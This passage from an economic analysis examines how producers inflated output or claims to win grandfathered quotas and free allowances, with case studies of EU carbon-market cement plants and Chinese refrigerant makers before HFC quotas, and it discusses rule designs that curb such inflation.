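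| Total for 2005–2007 | 2009 working paper | 2011 article |
|---|---|---|
| Over-allocation, million allowances | 376 | 280 |
| Abatement, million tonnes | 107 | 247 |
| Emissions inflation, million tonnes | 119 | 73 |
| Net effect on emissions, million tonnes | +12 | −174 |

The working paper estimated over-allocation at 6% of the total and emissions inflation at 2%, and concluded that the scheme had slightly raised emissions. The article estimated that the scheme reduced them by 174 million tonnes, or roughly 3%. The article deserves more weight because it is later and peer-reviewed, but the size of the reversal shows that the result depends heavily on the model.

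Even the lower figure for inflation is doubtful. It is little more than 1% of the roughly 6 billion tonnes that the plants emitted, and a model could easily be wrong by that much. Errors in opposite directions do not cancel, because the study adds up abatement and inflation separately. If the scheme had no effect, but the model's estimate was 10 million tonnes too high for one country and 10 million too low for another, the study would show 10 million tonnes of abatement and 10 million of inflation.

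The studies provide very little evidence on whether owners emitted more in the hope of future allowances. The working paper attributed the inflation to over-allocation and possible uncertainty about later allocation methods, and the article says only that it was "possibly due to uncertainty about future policy design features". Over-allocation alone is a weak explanation, because a worthless allowance removes the reason to cut emissions but gives a plant no reason to emit more than it would have without the scheme. The hope of a larger allocation would give it a reason to emit more. Trade would too, since generators in a country with plenty of allowances could have sold power to a country with few, raising emissions in the first and lowering them in the second.

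Researchers would need to know which plants expected 2005 to 2007 to count, and whether those plants' emissions rose more than others', to separate these explanations. National totals cannot show this. The UK government's *An Evidence Review of the EU ETS* notes that early studies of the scheme had a similar limit because their estimates were too coarse to attribute emission cuts to particular sectors.

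### Cement plants just above the threshold

The evidence is much better for the cement industry after 2012, because the rule cut free allowances sharply at set output thresholds. If a plant's output fell below 50% of its historic level, it received half of its free allowances the next year. Below 25% it received a quarter, and below 10% none. The EU wanted to stop giving plants free allowances for clinker they no longer made. Output in 2012 determined the allowances for 2013, and demand for cement had roughly halved in several countries since 2007, so many plants were near a threshold.

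Branger and colleagues give the example of a plant with a historic output of 1 million tonnes of clinker that would normally make 400,000 in 2012. If it makes another 100,000 tonnes, it reaches the threshold for keeping its full allocation of about 722,000 allowances instead of half. At €8 each, the additional allowances are worth €2.89 million. The extra clinker emits 80,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which costs €0.64 million to cover, leaving about €2.25 million. The plant can therefore lose up to €22 on each extra tonne, excluding the carbon cost, and still make money overall. The next table repeats the calculation for plants at other distances from the threshold.

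| Usual output, tonnes | Extra output needed, tonnes | Gain after carbon costs | Loss it can bear per extra tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| 480,000 | 20,000 | €2.76 million | €138 |
| 450,000 | 50,000 | €2.57 million | €51 |
| 400,000 | 100,000 | €2.25 million | €22 |
| 300,000 | 200,000 | €1.61 million | €8 |

A plant near the threshold could have sold its extra clinker for almost nothing and still not lost money. For the plant at 400,000 tonnes, €22 would pay to move each extra tonne about 260 kilometres by road, or the distance from Alexandria to Rotterdam by sea. A plant already above 50% gained no allowances by producing more, and could cut its output to the threshold without losing any. A company with several plants could therefore gain by moving production from a busy plant to an idle one.

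To measure the response, Branger and colleagues studied 246 clinker plants. Plants do not publish their output, but the EU publishes their emissions, which closely track clinker production. The researchers used past data on national cement consumption, economic growth and each plant's size, carbon intensity and distance from the coast to predict what each plant would have made in 2012 without the thresholds. They ran the prediction 10,000 different ways to allow for error.

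In the countries where demand had fallen most, plants' actual output clustered just above 25% and 50% of historic output, while their predicted output did not. At the predicted output, 50 plants there would have had their allowances cut, but only 20 did. Plants in countries with steadier demand clustered much less. A slump can explain why plants made less clinker, but not why output at so many of them stopped falling just above the same two percentages.

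Some companies moved production between plants in the way the rule encouraged. The table shows the four examples that Branger and colleagues chose as most consistent with this. It gives each plant's emissions as a percentage of their historic level, which approximates output. The researchers checked these percentages against the allowances that plants later received and found that plants above 45% had passed the 50% threshold.

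| Company | Plant | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek company | 1 | 34% | 49% |
| | 2 | 77% | 66% |
| | 3 | 11% | 0% |
| Spanish company | 1 | 42% | 50% |
| | 2 | 57% | 46% |
| | 3 | 68% | 56% |
| Hungarian company | 1 | 41% | 46% |
| | 2 | 68% | 50% |
| Portuguese company | 1 | 34% | 64% |
| | 2 | 55% | 51% |
| | 3 | 71% | 60% |

Both of the Hungarian company's plants ended barely over the threshold, as did two of the Spanish company's three. The Portuguese company fits this pattern less well, since it raised its first plant's output well beyond what it needed to secure the allowances. It may have had another reason to favour that plant. Cement executives also confirmed in interviews that they arranged production to keep as many plants as possible above the thresholds, which is more direct evidence of motive than most of the other cases offer.

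Branger and colleagues estimate that the thresholds led European plants to make 6.4 million extra tonnes of clinker in 2012, about 5% of output, with a 95% range of 2.3 to 10.2 million. Their earlier working paper, *EU ETS, free allocations and activity level thresholds* (Branger, Ponssard and colleagues, 2014), estimated 5.8 million. The effect came entirely from countries with weak demand. Output was 28% above the prediction in Spain and 56% above it in Greece. The estimate for countries with steadier demand is slightly negative and could easily be zero.

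Companies exported part of the clinker. Net clinker exports from the weak-demand countries rose from 1.9 million tonnes in 2011 to 6.2 million in 2012, mostly to Africa and Latin America. Most of that rise would probably have happened anyway, because companies export more when they can't sell at home. Branger and colleagues attribute only 1.6 million tonnes of it to the thresholds, along with 1.7 million tonnes of clinker inside exported cement. They assign the other 3.9 million of those countries' 7.2 million extra tonnes to cement with a higher clinker content, though they had no data on stockpiles and some of it may have been stored. Companies usually replace part of the clinker in cement with cheaper materials such as slag. In Spain, clinker's share of cement had been falling, but it rose from 76% to 82% in 2012.

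Branger and colleagues estimate that the cement industry would have lost about 21 million allowances under the thresholds if no company had gamed them. By producing more, companies kept 14.8 million of these, or about 70%. After covering 5.8 million tonnes of extra emissions, they had a net gain of 9 million allowances, worth about €70 million at the time. Their profit was less than that, since they also paid for transport, gave discounts to foreign buyers and used clinker where slag would have been cheaper.

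These estimates assume that the thresholds did not change the price or consumption of cement in Europe. If some of the extra clinker reached customers at home, the breakdown of where it went would be wrong. The evidence also covers only the first year the rule applied. Neither problem explains the clustering at the thresholds.

These companies produced more to keep the allowances they received under their existing baselines, not to raise the baselines, because the EU had already fixed the historic output figures. Norway's cement firms had also exported surplus production to keep their shares of the home market, but they built kilns to do so, whereas the plants in 2012 used kilns that were partly idle.

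### Surpluses that nobody had to produce for

Most over-allocation has simpler explanations than companies deliberately emitting more. Governments wrote the early plans themselves, and each could favour its own industry with a generous forecast. A company that persuaded its government to forecast rapid growth would get more allowances without burning extra fuel. *Emission projections 2008-2012 versus NAPs II* (Neuhoff, Ferrario and colleagues, 2006) found that the plans governments had proposed for the second phase together exceeded the past trend in emissions, and estimated a 15% chance that emissions would stay below the cap even at a carbon price of zero. Marchioro cites research that linked excessive allocations in national plans to concerns about lobbying.

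In 2013, cement plants received about 40 million more allowances than they would have if the EU had based allocations on their expected 2012 output. Gaming the thresholds accounts for 14.8 million of these. Most of the rest went to plants whose baselines still dated from the boom years before the slump. Without the thresholds, the surplus would have reached 46 million. With a one-off baseline, owners have little to gain by producing more later, but they keep receiving allowances for output they no longer produce. The EU added the thresholds to correct this, but they gave owners a new reason to inflate output.

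Studies of how plants respond to free allowances do not suggest widespread inflation either. Several that Marchioro cites found that plants' emissions hardly depended on how many allowances they had received. This is only indirect evidence, because plants may respond differently to the chance of winning more allowances than to those they already hold. Her own results are better evidence that owners react to allocation rules in advance. French plants that faced larger cuts in free allowances from 2013 reduced their emissions more than similar plants, and they began before the new rule took effect. Their baselines were already closed, though, and they cut emissions instead of raising them. At least a third of the reduction came from plants leaving the scheme or companies moving production between plants.

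### Free allowances after the 2026 proposal

Free allowances are now worth much more than when the cement plants responded to the thresholds. The campaign group Carbon Market Watch counts nearly 500 million of them in 2024, with a market value of over €32 billion, or about €65 each. That is eight times the price in the cement example. At €65 and with the same thresholds, the plant making 400,000 tonnes could have lost more than €180, instead of €22, on each extra tonne and still broken even.

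On 17 July 2026 the European Commission proposed to continue free allocation until 2040, according to *EU Commission publishes EU ETS review proposal* (2026) by ICAP, a partnership of governments that run carbon markets. Industries that the EU also protects with a carbon charge on imports were due to lose their free allowances by 2034, but under the proposal they would keep some until 2038. From 2031, owners would have to submit a plan for investing in cleaner production in Europe. They would receive 80% of their free allowances once the authorities approved the plan, and the rest after showing results.

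The plan would have to cover investments equal to the full value of the free allowances. This could weaken the incentive to inflate output, since an allowance is worth less if the company must invest its value than if it can sell the allowance and keep the money. But it would make little difference to a company that had planned the investments anyway. Parliament and the national governments still have to agree on the proposal, and EU leaders hope for a deal by the end of March 2027.

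An update to the benchmarks for heat and fuel had reduced free allocation for 2026 to 2030, and industry and several governments objected. Infobae's *La UE acuerda aumentar en 120 millones los derechos gratuitos de emisión* (2026) reported that negotiators for Parliament and the governments provisionally agreed on 12 November 2026 to raise it. The Brussels Times' *EU strikes carbon deal giving energy-intensive sectors millions in free allowances* puts the increase at about 121 million allowances, or 24 million a year across the industries concerned. That total is about eight times the 14.8 million allowances that the cement companies had to make millions of tonnes of unneeded clinker to keep.

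## Chinese refrigerant makers before the 2024 production quotas

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) are the gases that carry heat in most modern air conditioners, refrigerators and car cooling systems. Manufacturers adopted them to replace hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which damage the ozone layer. HFCs do not damage the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. According to iGDP's *F Gases Reduction Efforts and Perspectives in China* (2024), a tonne of R32, the usual gas in Chinese home air conditioners, causes as much warming over a century as 771 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The figure is 1,530 for R134a, which is used in car air conditioning, and 3,740 for R125, an ingredient in several refrigerant blends. China makes about 70% of the world's HFCs and exports roughly half of its output, according to an expert quoted in Inside Climate News' *China Moves to Freeze Production of Climate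 Super-Pollutants*.

In October 2016, the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, agreed in Kigali to cut HFCs as well. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat expects the Kigali Amendment to prevent emissions equal to more than 80 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050. China and most other developing countries have this baseline:

baseline = average HFCs in 2020–2022 + 65% of the HCFC baseline

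Each country has one baseline for production and another for consumption (production plus imports minus exports). Both are measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, so a tonne of R125 adds about five times as much as a tonne of R32. The HCFC baseline comes from the earlier phase-out of those gases, so no one could raise it any longer. China had to freeze HFCs at the baseline in 2024 and must cut them from that level by 10% in 2029, 30% in 2035, 50% in 2040 and 80% in 2045.

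EFCTC's *Kigali Amendment* shows that developed countries received a similar formula, but with average HFCs from 2011 to 2013. Those years were over by the time of the agreement, while China's reference period was still more than three years away, so its producers had time to prepare.

The amendment did not settle how China would divide its national total among producers, but the producers could guess from experience, because China had set quotas for HCFC production since 2013. They also knew that a quota might be valuable. China Chemical Reporter, a trade magazine, notes that HCFC prices rose considerably once quotas made the gases scarce.

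### New plants in 2019

China Chemical Reporter reports 80,000 tonnes of new yearly capacity for R32 in 2019, 60,000 for R125 and 30,000 for R134a. It says some producers sped up construction to start making HFCs before the reference period and compete for more quota later.

By September 2022, Chinese plants could make about 1.18 million tonnes a year of the three gases. They made 552,000 tonnes in 2021, or 47% of that capacity. Both figures come from *配额之争尘埃落定 氟化工产业格局有望重塑* (2023), for which the financial newspaper *Securities Times* interviewed several producers. The plants probably used somewhat more of their capacity than this. The newspaper puts R134a output in 2021 at 151,000 tonnes, but the national R134a quota for 2026, which the government derived from audited output, was about 211,000 tonnes. Even if the plants had made 211,000 tonnes, more than a third of R134a capacity would have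 been unused.

### Three years of low prices

According to a broker's report by Wang and Wang (2023), *第三代制冷剂配额锁定基期结束，行业拐点临近*, HFC prices began to fall sharply in 2019, before any output counted towards the quotas. In 2020 Juhua, the largest producer of R32 and R134a by capacity, sold 46% more HFCs to outside customers than the year before, at prices 32% lower. Its revenue from those sales must therefore have stayed almost the same, although it had to make and ship the extra gas. Juhua's net profit fell from 899 million yuan in 2019 to 95 million in 2020 (a dollar is worth about seven yuan). Profits also fell at two other producers, from 646 million to 222 million yuan at Sanmei and from 139 million to 102 million at Yonghe.

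Prices recovered for a while in late 2021, but Wang and Wang attribute this to more expensive raw materials. By August 2022, producers across the industry were losing money on R32 and R134a, according to *巨化股份 (600160)* (2022), another broker's report. At the end of that year, *Securities Times* found producers offering R32 at 12,000 to 14,000 yuan a tonne when it cost about 18,000 to make. At 2021 output, a loss of 5,000 yuan a tonne would come to about 1.2 billion yuan a year for R32 alone. The average annual loss was probably lower, since prices were better for part of the period.

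The companies' total profits are a poor guide to what the race cost them. Juhua's annual report summary (2023) shows that its total profit rose to 2.4 billion yuan in 2022, because it also sells HCFCs, fluorinated plastics and many other chemicals. The same summary reports strong profits on HCFCs, whose output the government already limited, and losses on some HFCs, so Juhua's managers could see from their own accounts how valuable a quota was.

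The refrigerant maker Sanmei (2023) told shareholders that companies had expanded and put more HFCs on the market in recent years to obtain larger quotas. Juhua, another producer, called the competition for expected quotas exceptionally fierce. Companies with poor results have some reason to blame competition that has just ended, but China's environment ministry gave the same explanation. In the explanatory note to its draft quota plan for 2024, it wrote that producers had kept supplies plentiful during the reference period to increase their quotas.

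Some companies also changed their behaviour as the period ended. Yonghe told *Securities Times* that it had stopped making R32 a month or two before, because it expected its quota to be roughly large enough and could not keep ignoring profit. A Sanmei representative asked why anyone would sell at a loss in 2023, when sales no longer affected quotas. Sanmei made 30,930 tonnes of refrigerants in the first quarter of 2023, a third less than its quarterly average in 2022.

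The drop in output looks like what would happen to money-losing fishing trips once a catch no longer counted, but other things were also slowing Sanmei's business. Over the same period, its outside sales of hydrogen fluoride, a raw material that needs no quota, fell by 26%, and its outside sales of refrigerants fell by 24%. The end of the reference period may explain why Sanmei cut refrigerant output by more than its sales fell, but it doesn't explain the whole decline.

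### Other reasons for the glut

The pandemic held back demand. A Juhua manager told *Securities Times* that customers had bought less than normal for three years. But demand in 2022 was weak rather than collapsing. Sanmei cites official figures showing that China made 1.8% more room air conditioners and 3.4% more cars that year than in 2021, while freezer output fell by 23%. Weak demand can explain low prices, but not why Juhua sold 46% more in 2020.

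Some of the industry's losses would have occurred even if nobody had expected quotas, because costs also rose. In 2022, Sanmei paid 52% more for tetrachloroethylene, one of its raw materials. Its profit fell by 9% that year, even though its average refrigerant price rose by almost 10%. For the first quarter of 2021, Sanmei (2021) reported 19% more revenue but 36% less profit, or 12% less excluding one-off items.

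Producers also had reason to build because R32 was replacing HCFCs in new air conditioners. China's HCFC production quotas fell by 133,600 tonnes over nine years, from 426,400 tonnes in 2013 to 292,800 in 2022, while producers added 170,000 tonnes of capacity for the three main HFCs in 2019 alone. They may have been preparing for the larger HCFC cuts due in 2025, but that would not require enough capacity to make twice what customers were buying.

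Exports of R32 and R134a rose in 2019, which could explain some of the new capacity for those gases. But producers also added 60,000 tonnes of capacity for R125, even though its exports fell sharply that year and air-conditioner makers were moving from blends containing R125 to pure R32. Unless the producers badly misjudged the market, the coming quotas are a more likely reason than demand for adding so much.

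Once the plants were built, their owners had an ordinary reason to run them at a loss, because a producer that has already paid for its plant will keep selling as long as the price covers materials and energy. The surplus capacity would therefore have depressed prices under any quota rule. The evidence that producers inflated output is strong, because the companies and the ministry both say so, but nobody has estimated by how much. An estimate would require predicting each plant's output without the coming quotas, with a method like the one Branger and colleagues used for European cement.

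### A freeze on plants, then quotas for each gas

On 28 December 2021, three government bodies banned companies from building or expanding plants to make R32, R125, R134a and two other HFCs from 1 January 2022. Companies renovating or moving a plant could not increase its capacity for these gases. According to IGSD's *China Issues Policy to Control New Production Capacity for Selected HFCs*, the ban covered gases made for uses such as refrigerants and foam-making, and exempted projects whose environmental assessments the authorities had already approved. Inside Climate News reports that the five gases made up more than 75% of China's HFC output.

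The freeze on new capacity came too late to affect most of the competition for quota, because two of the three reference years had passed and producers with half their capacity idle could still raise output in the third. *Securities Times* gives R32 capacity as 499,000 tonnes at the end of 2021 and 502,000 the following September, so expansion did nearly stop. But R32 was selling below cost, so few companies would have wanted to build more capacity anyway.

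The ministry then had outside auditors check every producer's output for 2020 to 2022. Under its draft quota plan for 2024, each producer's quota for a gas was its average verified output of that gas over the three years. Producers could transfer quota to each other. They could also move up to 10% from one gas to another if this did not raise the total in carbon dioxide equivalent. A company that had dismantled its plant received nothing, so a producer planning to close had reason to leave the plant standing. The government published the final plan on 6 November 2023, with a production ceiling of 1.853 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, according to ChemRadar's *China Establishes HFCs Quota* (2023).

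Quotas were based on output rather than capacity, so producers gained most by running their plants hard. Sanmei did this better than its rivals, judging by the quotas in its half-year report for 2026.

| Gas | National capacity, end of 2021 (tonnes) | National quota, 2026 (tonnes) | Sanmei's share of capacity | Sanmei's share of quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R32 | 499,000 | 283,000 | 8.0% | 11.7% |
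| R125 | 369,000 | 168,000 | 14.1% | 18.3% |
| R134a | 388,000 | 211,000 | 16.8% | 23.6% |

Transfers and later increases have changed the original quotas somewhat, but Sanmei has the same capacity for these gases as in 2022. Its quotas cover 83% of its R32 capacity and 77% of its R134a capacity, while the national R32 and R134a quotas equal just over half of 2021 capacity.

At the end of 2021, Juhua had 26% of R32 capacity, 18% of R134a and 14% of R125. Dongyue, a producer in Shandong, had 12% of R32 and 16% of R125. Juhua expected the largest quota of any company, and by January 2024 it had taken control of Feiyuan, another refrigerant maker, as Jin, Bi and Li note in *拐点已现，行则将至* (2024). A company that buys a rival after the quotas are set gains the rival's quota without having to produce more during the reference period.

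### Profits after the quotas

Sanmei's accounts show how much the market changed. The table gives company-wide profits in yuan, averaged by month because the periods differ in length.

| Period | Average refrigerant price per tonne | Net profit per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 23,539 | 45 million |
| 2022 | 25,794 | 40 million |
| Last quarter of 2022 | about 24,100 | 8 million |
| First half of 2025 | 39,038 | 166 million |
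| First half of 2026 | 47,651 | 178 million |

In the first half of 2026, Sanmei made 14% less refrigerant than in an average half of 2022 and sold it for 85% more per tonne. Its cost of goods sold was less than half its revenue. Yonghe earned 139 million yuan in 2019 and, according to its annual report (2025), 251 million in 2024, the first year of the quotas. Recovering demand and tighter HCFC quotas probably helped, but Sanmei attributes its profits to higher refrigerant prices and much of the price rise to limits on supply.

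At these prices, selling at a loss in 2022 looks like a good investment. An extra tonne of R32 made that year might have lost 5,000 yuan, but because quotas were based on a three-year average, it added a third of a tonne to the producer's yearly quota. Sanmei's average price in early 2026 was almost 22,000 yuan a tonne above its 2022 level. If costs had stayed the same, a third of a tonne would earn about 7,300 yuan a year and recover the loss in roughly eight months. The actual wait would have been longer, because prices were lower when the quotas began, and R32 may have gained less than Sanmei's average. Producers still had time to recover the loss, since the quotas don't start to shrink until 2029, but they didn't know in 2022 how far prices would rise.

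The government has since raised total HFC production quotas slightly, to 797,845 tonnes for 2026, 5,963 more than in 2025. According to CHEAA, a Chinese appliance industry site, the increase was meant to ease shortages and steady prices for appliance makers.

### Did the race raise the national total?

China's rule worked like the percentage cut in the earlier three-producer example, not the fixed cap. The ministry set each company's quota at its full average output, so an extra tonne of output raised both the company's quota and the HFC part of China's national baseline.

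Companies competed for quota shares before the quotas began, by competing for sales. Customers needed only so much refrigerant, so a producer that wanted to increase its output had to cut prices to take orders from rivals. If Juhua won a 1,000-tonne order that would have gone to Dongyue, Juhua's baseline rose, Dongyue's fell by the same amount, and the national total didn't change. The total rose only if low prices led customers to use or store more, or if producers stored gas they couldn't sell.

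*China's emissions of climate-harming refrigerants*, by the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency, reports that China consumed HFCs equivalent to 769.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2023. This was 85% of its consumption baseline of about 904 million tonnes, leaving a gap of some 135 million. Most of this gap comes from the 65% HCFC addition to the baseline rather than from producers' efforts to inflate output.

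The ministry has not published the two parts of the baseline separately, but they can be roughly estimated from China's HCFC quotas for 2013, the year it froze those gases. Of the 426,400 tonnes, about 66% was for use in China and 72% was HCFC-22, which the treaty counts as 1,810 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne. If HCFC-22 also made up 72% of domestic use, it accounted for about 367 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The other HCFCs add perhaps 83 million, assuming the mix that Sanmei's 2022 quotas imply. Taking 65% of the total gives about 290 million tonnes, more than twice the gap. That leaves roughly 610 million for average HFC consumption in 2020 to 2022.

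The table shows how the baseline would change without the HCFC addition, or if producers had made some of the HFCs only to win quota.

| Case | Baseline, million tonnes | 2023 consumption as a share of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Actual baseline | 904 | 85% |
| Without inflated output, if it was 10% of the HFC part | 843 | 91% |
| Without inflated output, if it was 20% of the HFC part | 782 | 98% |
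| Without the HCFC addition | about 610 | 126% |

Without the HCFC addition, China would have been well over its baseline in 2023. The addition is about 240 million tonnes even if it includes only HCFC-22, so this conclusion does not depend on the guess about the other gases. Inflated output may have widened the gap, but it could explain the whole gap only if it made up 22% of the HFC part of the baseline.

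The estimate also gives some reason to doubt that inflation was so large, at least within China. If producers had sold large amounts of unneeded gas in China, consumption should have dropped when they stopped. Instead, it was about a quarter higher in 2023 than the average for the reference period. Rising demand could have hidden a drop, though customers using up old stocks would have lowered the 2023 figure. Producers may also have exported much of the extra gas, which would have raised China's production baseline but not its consumption baseline.

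By the same rough method, the HCFC addition to the production baseline is about 440 million tonnes, nearly a quarter of the ceiling. The ministry seems to have worried about the size of the total. In 2024 it held back part of the addition from companies and said it wanted to avoid adding to the oversupply.

Many countries without a large refrigerant industry have similar room to grow. In a 2025 briefing, the Environmental Investigation Agency found that only 14 of 122 countries had reported consuming more HFCs than their baselines allowed. The group blames the Kigali formula for giving countries too much room. Even after the 10% cut in 2029, China will be able to consume about 45 million tonnes more than it did in 2023, and the next cut is not until 2035.

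## What the cases share and which baseline rules curb inflation

Producers in all five cases could hope that a higher figure would bring them more quota or more free permits. Which figure they raised, and how, depended largely on what counted under the rules and who checked it.

| Case | What the baseline measured | Notice producers had | Who checked the figures | What producers inflated | Size of the effect | Strength of the evidence |
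|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPEC in the 1980s | Reserves were one of several criteria that OPEC discussed but never adopted | Two to six years after the first quotas | No outsider | Reported reserves | At most 237 billion barrels, part of it probably genuine | Moderate on timing, weak on motive |
| OPEC+ in 2026 | Capacity a country can sustain for a year | About two years | Outside consultants | Capacity claims, chiefly Iraq's | 6% to 22% above the audit | Good on claims, weak on building |
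| Fisheries | Past catches, or tonnage of ships for jack mackerel | From none to several years | National agencies; for mackerel, mostly each state for its own ships | Tonnage and catch of at least one ship | 49,173 tons of ship and 41,315 tonnes of fish; no estimate for any fleet | Strong for that ship, weak for fleets |
| EU carbon allowances | Emissions, later output | About eight months before 2012 began | Authorities, using verified emissions from 2005 | Cement clinker output | 6.4 million tonnes, or 5% of output | Strong for cement, weak for the pilot phase |
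| Chinese refrigerants | Average output in 2020–2022 | Over three years | Outside auditors, afterwards | Output, after a burst of building | No estimate | Strong on motive, weak on size |

Producers mostly inflated their figures in the cheapest way that the checks allowed. OPEC governments, whose reserves no outsider could check, announced larger ones. European cement companies and Chinese refrigerant makers had to show real output, so they overproduced. Where quotas depended on capacity, as in the Norwegian cement cartel and the German coal syndicate, firms built more capacity.

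The exceptions are in OPEC+. Iraq claimed far more than the auditors found, the UAE added a lot of capacity but left before it could benefit from the audit, and Iran's output fell during the months that were meant to set its baseline.

Only the cement case has a good estimate for a whole industry, and 5% is not a safe guess for other industries, because the thresholds rewarded cement plants unusually well for a little more output. Inflated claims leave much less evidence than real output, so they may be more common than the table suggests. Researchers also tend to study industries where they already suspect gaming, so it is hard to say how often producers ignore the incentive.

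Costello and Grainger (2022), in *Grandfathering with Anticipation*, model firms that face no limits yet but expect the government to grandfather rights later. In the model, these firms overproduce in the meantime, which can leave both welfare and the environment worse off than if nobody expected any regulation. To illustrate the possible scale, Costello and Grainger simulate a hypothetical market among nearly 5,000 large fishing firms on the high seas.

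### A cutoff before the first news of talks

If the cutoff date falls before anyone hears of a quota, producers can dispute their records but can't add to them. In the earlier example, three producers made 60, 30 and 10 units under a cap of 80, and the smallest, C, raised its quota from 8 to 14.5 by making ten more units. With an earlier cutoff, C's quota would have stayed at 8. The legal scholar Jonathan Nash calls this approach retrospective allocation in *Allocation and Uncertainty*. He adds that legal uncertainty makes it harder for producers to adjust their behaviour, presumably because they can't tell which years to inflate.

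The US National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS 2013) announced a control date of 1 March 2013 for trawlers in the western Gulf of Alaska while the regional council was still considering whether to allocate fishing rights. It published the notice on 21 March, too late for trawlers to rush to increase their catch before the control date. In a directive, NMFS advises councils to consider setting such a date whenever they discuss an allocation.

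Control dates are not binding, so a producer can still gamble that managers will abandon one. A unit of quota in the example was worth 33.6, so C's possible gain of 6.5 units is worth about 220. If C sees a 30% chance that negotiators will abandon the cutoff, the gamble has an expected value of 66. C would accept a loss of 50 on a surge for that, but not a loss of 150.

The fisheries service defended its control date for Pacific whiting on similar grounds. It argued that if a council kept announcing dates and dropping them, fishers would treat each announcement as a signal to catch more. Judge Ikuta (2016), in *Pacific Dawn v. Pritzker*, accepted this as a good reason to keep the date, even though she doubted that fishing in 2003 or 2004 could count as "present participation" in a scheme adopted in 2010. She also accepted a later cutoff for processors, partly because a company can't move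 an onshore plant between fisheries as easily as it can move a boat. By the same reasoning, regulators can risk a later date in an industry where plants take years to build, provided that existing plants have little room to raise output.

An old date also hurts firms that grew for good reasons. Suppose C had doubled its output to 20 before anyone mentioned a cap, because its product was better. A cutoff before that growth gives it a quota of 8 instead of 14.5. At a rent of 5 a unit, C would have to pay its rivals about 33 a year to make up the difference. C can stay in business by buying quota, but the money goes to firms that didn't grow. The earlier the date, the more firms will have this complaint, and regulators can't easily tell these firms from speculators.

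Governments that always look back, as Iceland's does with new fishing quotas, may also teach producers to keep their records high at all times.

### Averages, audits and capacity freezes

When negotiators can't agree on an old date, they can average several years so that one good year counts for less. In the next table, which reruns the example, C makes ten extra units in one year unless otherwise noted, and the other producers don't change their output.

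| Rule | Quota of A | Quota of B | Quota of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single year | 43.6 | 21.8 | 14.5 |
| Three-year average | 46.5 | 23.2 | 10.3 |
| Average of the best two years out of three | 45.7 | 22.9 | 11.4 |
| Three-year average, C adds ten every year | 43.6 | 21.8 | 14.5 |
| Cutoff before the surge | 48.0 | 24.0 | 8.0 |

If C loses 15 on each extra unit, a one-year surge costs it 150. The surge pays under the single-year rule, where the added quota is worth 220, but not under the average, where it is worth 78. Surging in all three years costs 450, so it doesn't pay either.

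If an extra unit loses only 5, however, C can surge for all three years at a cost of 150 and still gain quota worth 220. Averaging therefore works best when some of the years are already over or when extra output is expensive. Chinese refrigerant makers knew all three of their years in advance and could expect valuable quotas, so the average did not stop them from surging. Averaging also reduces the damage that an accident or a war in one year does to a producer's baseline. Letting producers drop their worst year protects them further but restores part of the reward for a surge.

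An outside audit deters false claims if the auditors can see the underlying records and a false claim carries a penalty. Suppose C makes 10 units but claims 20, and auditors catch nine such claims in ten. If they merely correct the figure, C still has a one-in-ten chance of quota worth 220, so it should lie every time. A penalty of about 25 for each claim they catch would deter it. Negotiators may find even a small penalty hard to impose on a government, because the government can say it honestly disagrees with the auditors about how much a field or a plant could produce. An audit alone may also lead producers to overproduce or build extra capacity instead of making false claims.

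A freeze on new capacity during the talks stops the most expensive kind of gaming. It also limits output inflation if plants are already running near capacity. If C's plant could make at most 12 units, its quota could rise only to 9.4. But a producer with half its plant idle still has plenty of room to raise output, as the Chinese companies did when their freeze began in 2022.

The timing of a freeze matters as much as the timing of a cutoff. China gave four days' notice, which left companies no time to start new projects, but its ban exempted projects that already had environmental approval. Producers elsewhere who expect a similar exemption have reason to collect approvals early, because getting an approval costs much less than building.

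A freeze also protects incumbents. A newcomer with a cheaper process can't enter, and an existing firm can't build a better plant to displace a rival's old one. Firms that benefit may prefer long talks to a quick agreement. A freeze with an expiry date would limit the damage, though companies could prepare to build as soon as it ended.

### Benchmarks, equal shares and auctions

Regulators can rely less on a producer's own history instead of trying to protect it from manipulation. A benchmark usually replaces one figure that the producer controls and leaves another in place. The EU's benchmarks, for example, replaced a factory's past emissions but not its past output. For a production quota, regulators could count each plant's machines and assume that all plants run at the same rate. Producers would then gain nothing by claiming that their plants run more days a year than others, but they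 would still gain by installing more machines. The rule would also be unfair to a plant that really does run at a higher rate than the one assumed.

Regulators can also remove sudden steps from the formula. Branger and colleagues calculate that the output thresholds for cement plants cut free allocation by only 4%, whereas allocating allowances in proportion to output would have cut it by 32%. Plants would then have had no threshold to stay above, although each extra tonne would still have earned some allowances. In a separate summary, they recommend either proportional allocation, with cement consumption brought into the carbon market, or full auctioning with a carbon charge at the border.

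Whether allocations should follow past behaviour at all depends on the kind of market. Lange and Böhringer (2003), in *On the Design of Optimal Grandfathering Schemes for Emission Allowances*, study a two-period model in which firms know that their decisions now may affect their free allowances later. In a small market that takes its carbon price from outside, allocations should ideally not depend on anything an individual firm did in the first period. In a closed market, where the price adjusts, regulators can safely give out allowances in proportion to past emissions, plus an amount that no firm can influence, but they should not reward past output.

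Under the second result, firms can earn permits by polluting, but total emissions in a closed market still can't rise above the cap. If every tonne emitted today earns the same number of permits later, firms bid up today's permit price until the advantage of emitting more disappears. This works only if a cap already applies in the first period. Before the first cap, there is no permit price to rise and extra emissions add to the total, so negotiators designing a new quota can't rely on this result.

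Equal shares ignore history. Each of the three producers in the example would receive 26.7 units, although A makes 60 and C makes 10. If they couldn't trade shares and C kept making 10, total output would be about 63 instead of 80. If they could trade, A would have to buy from C the right to make units it used to make freely, so it would probably refuse to join. Producers could also gain extra shares by inflating the number of producers, for example by splitting one company into two.

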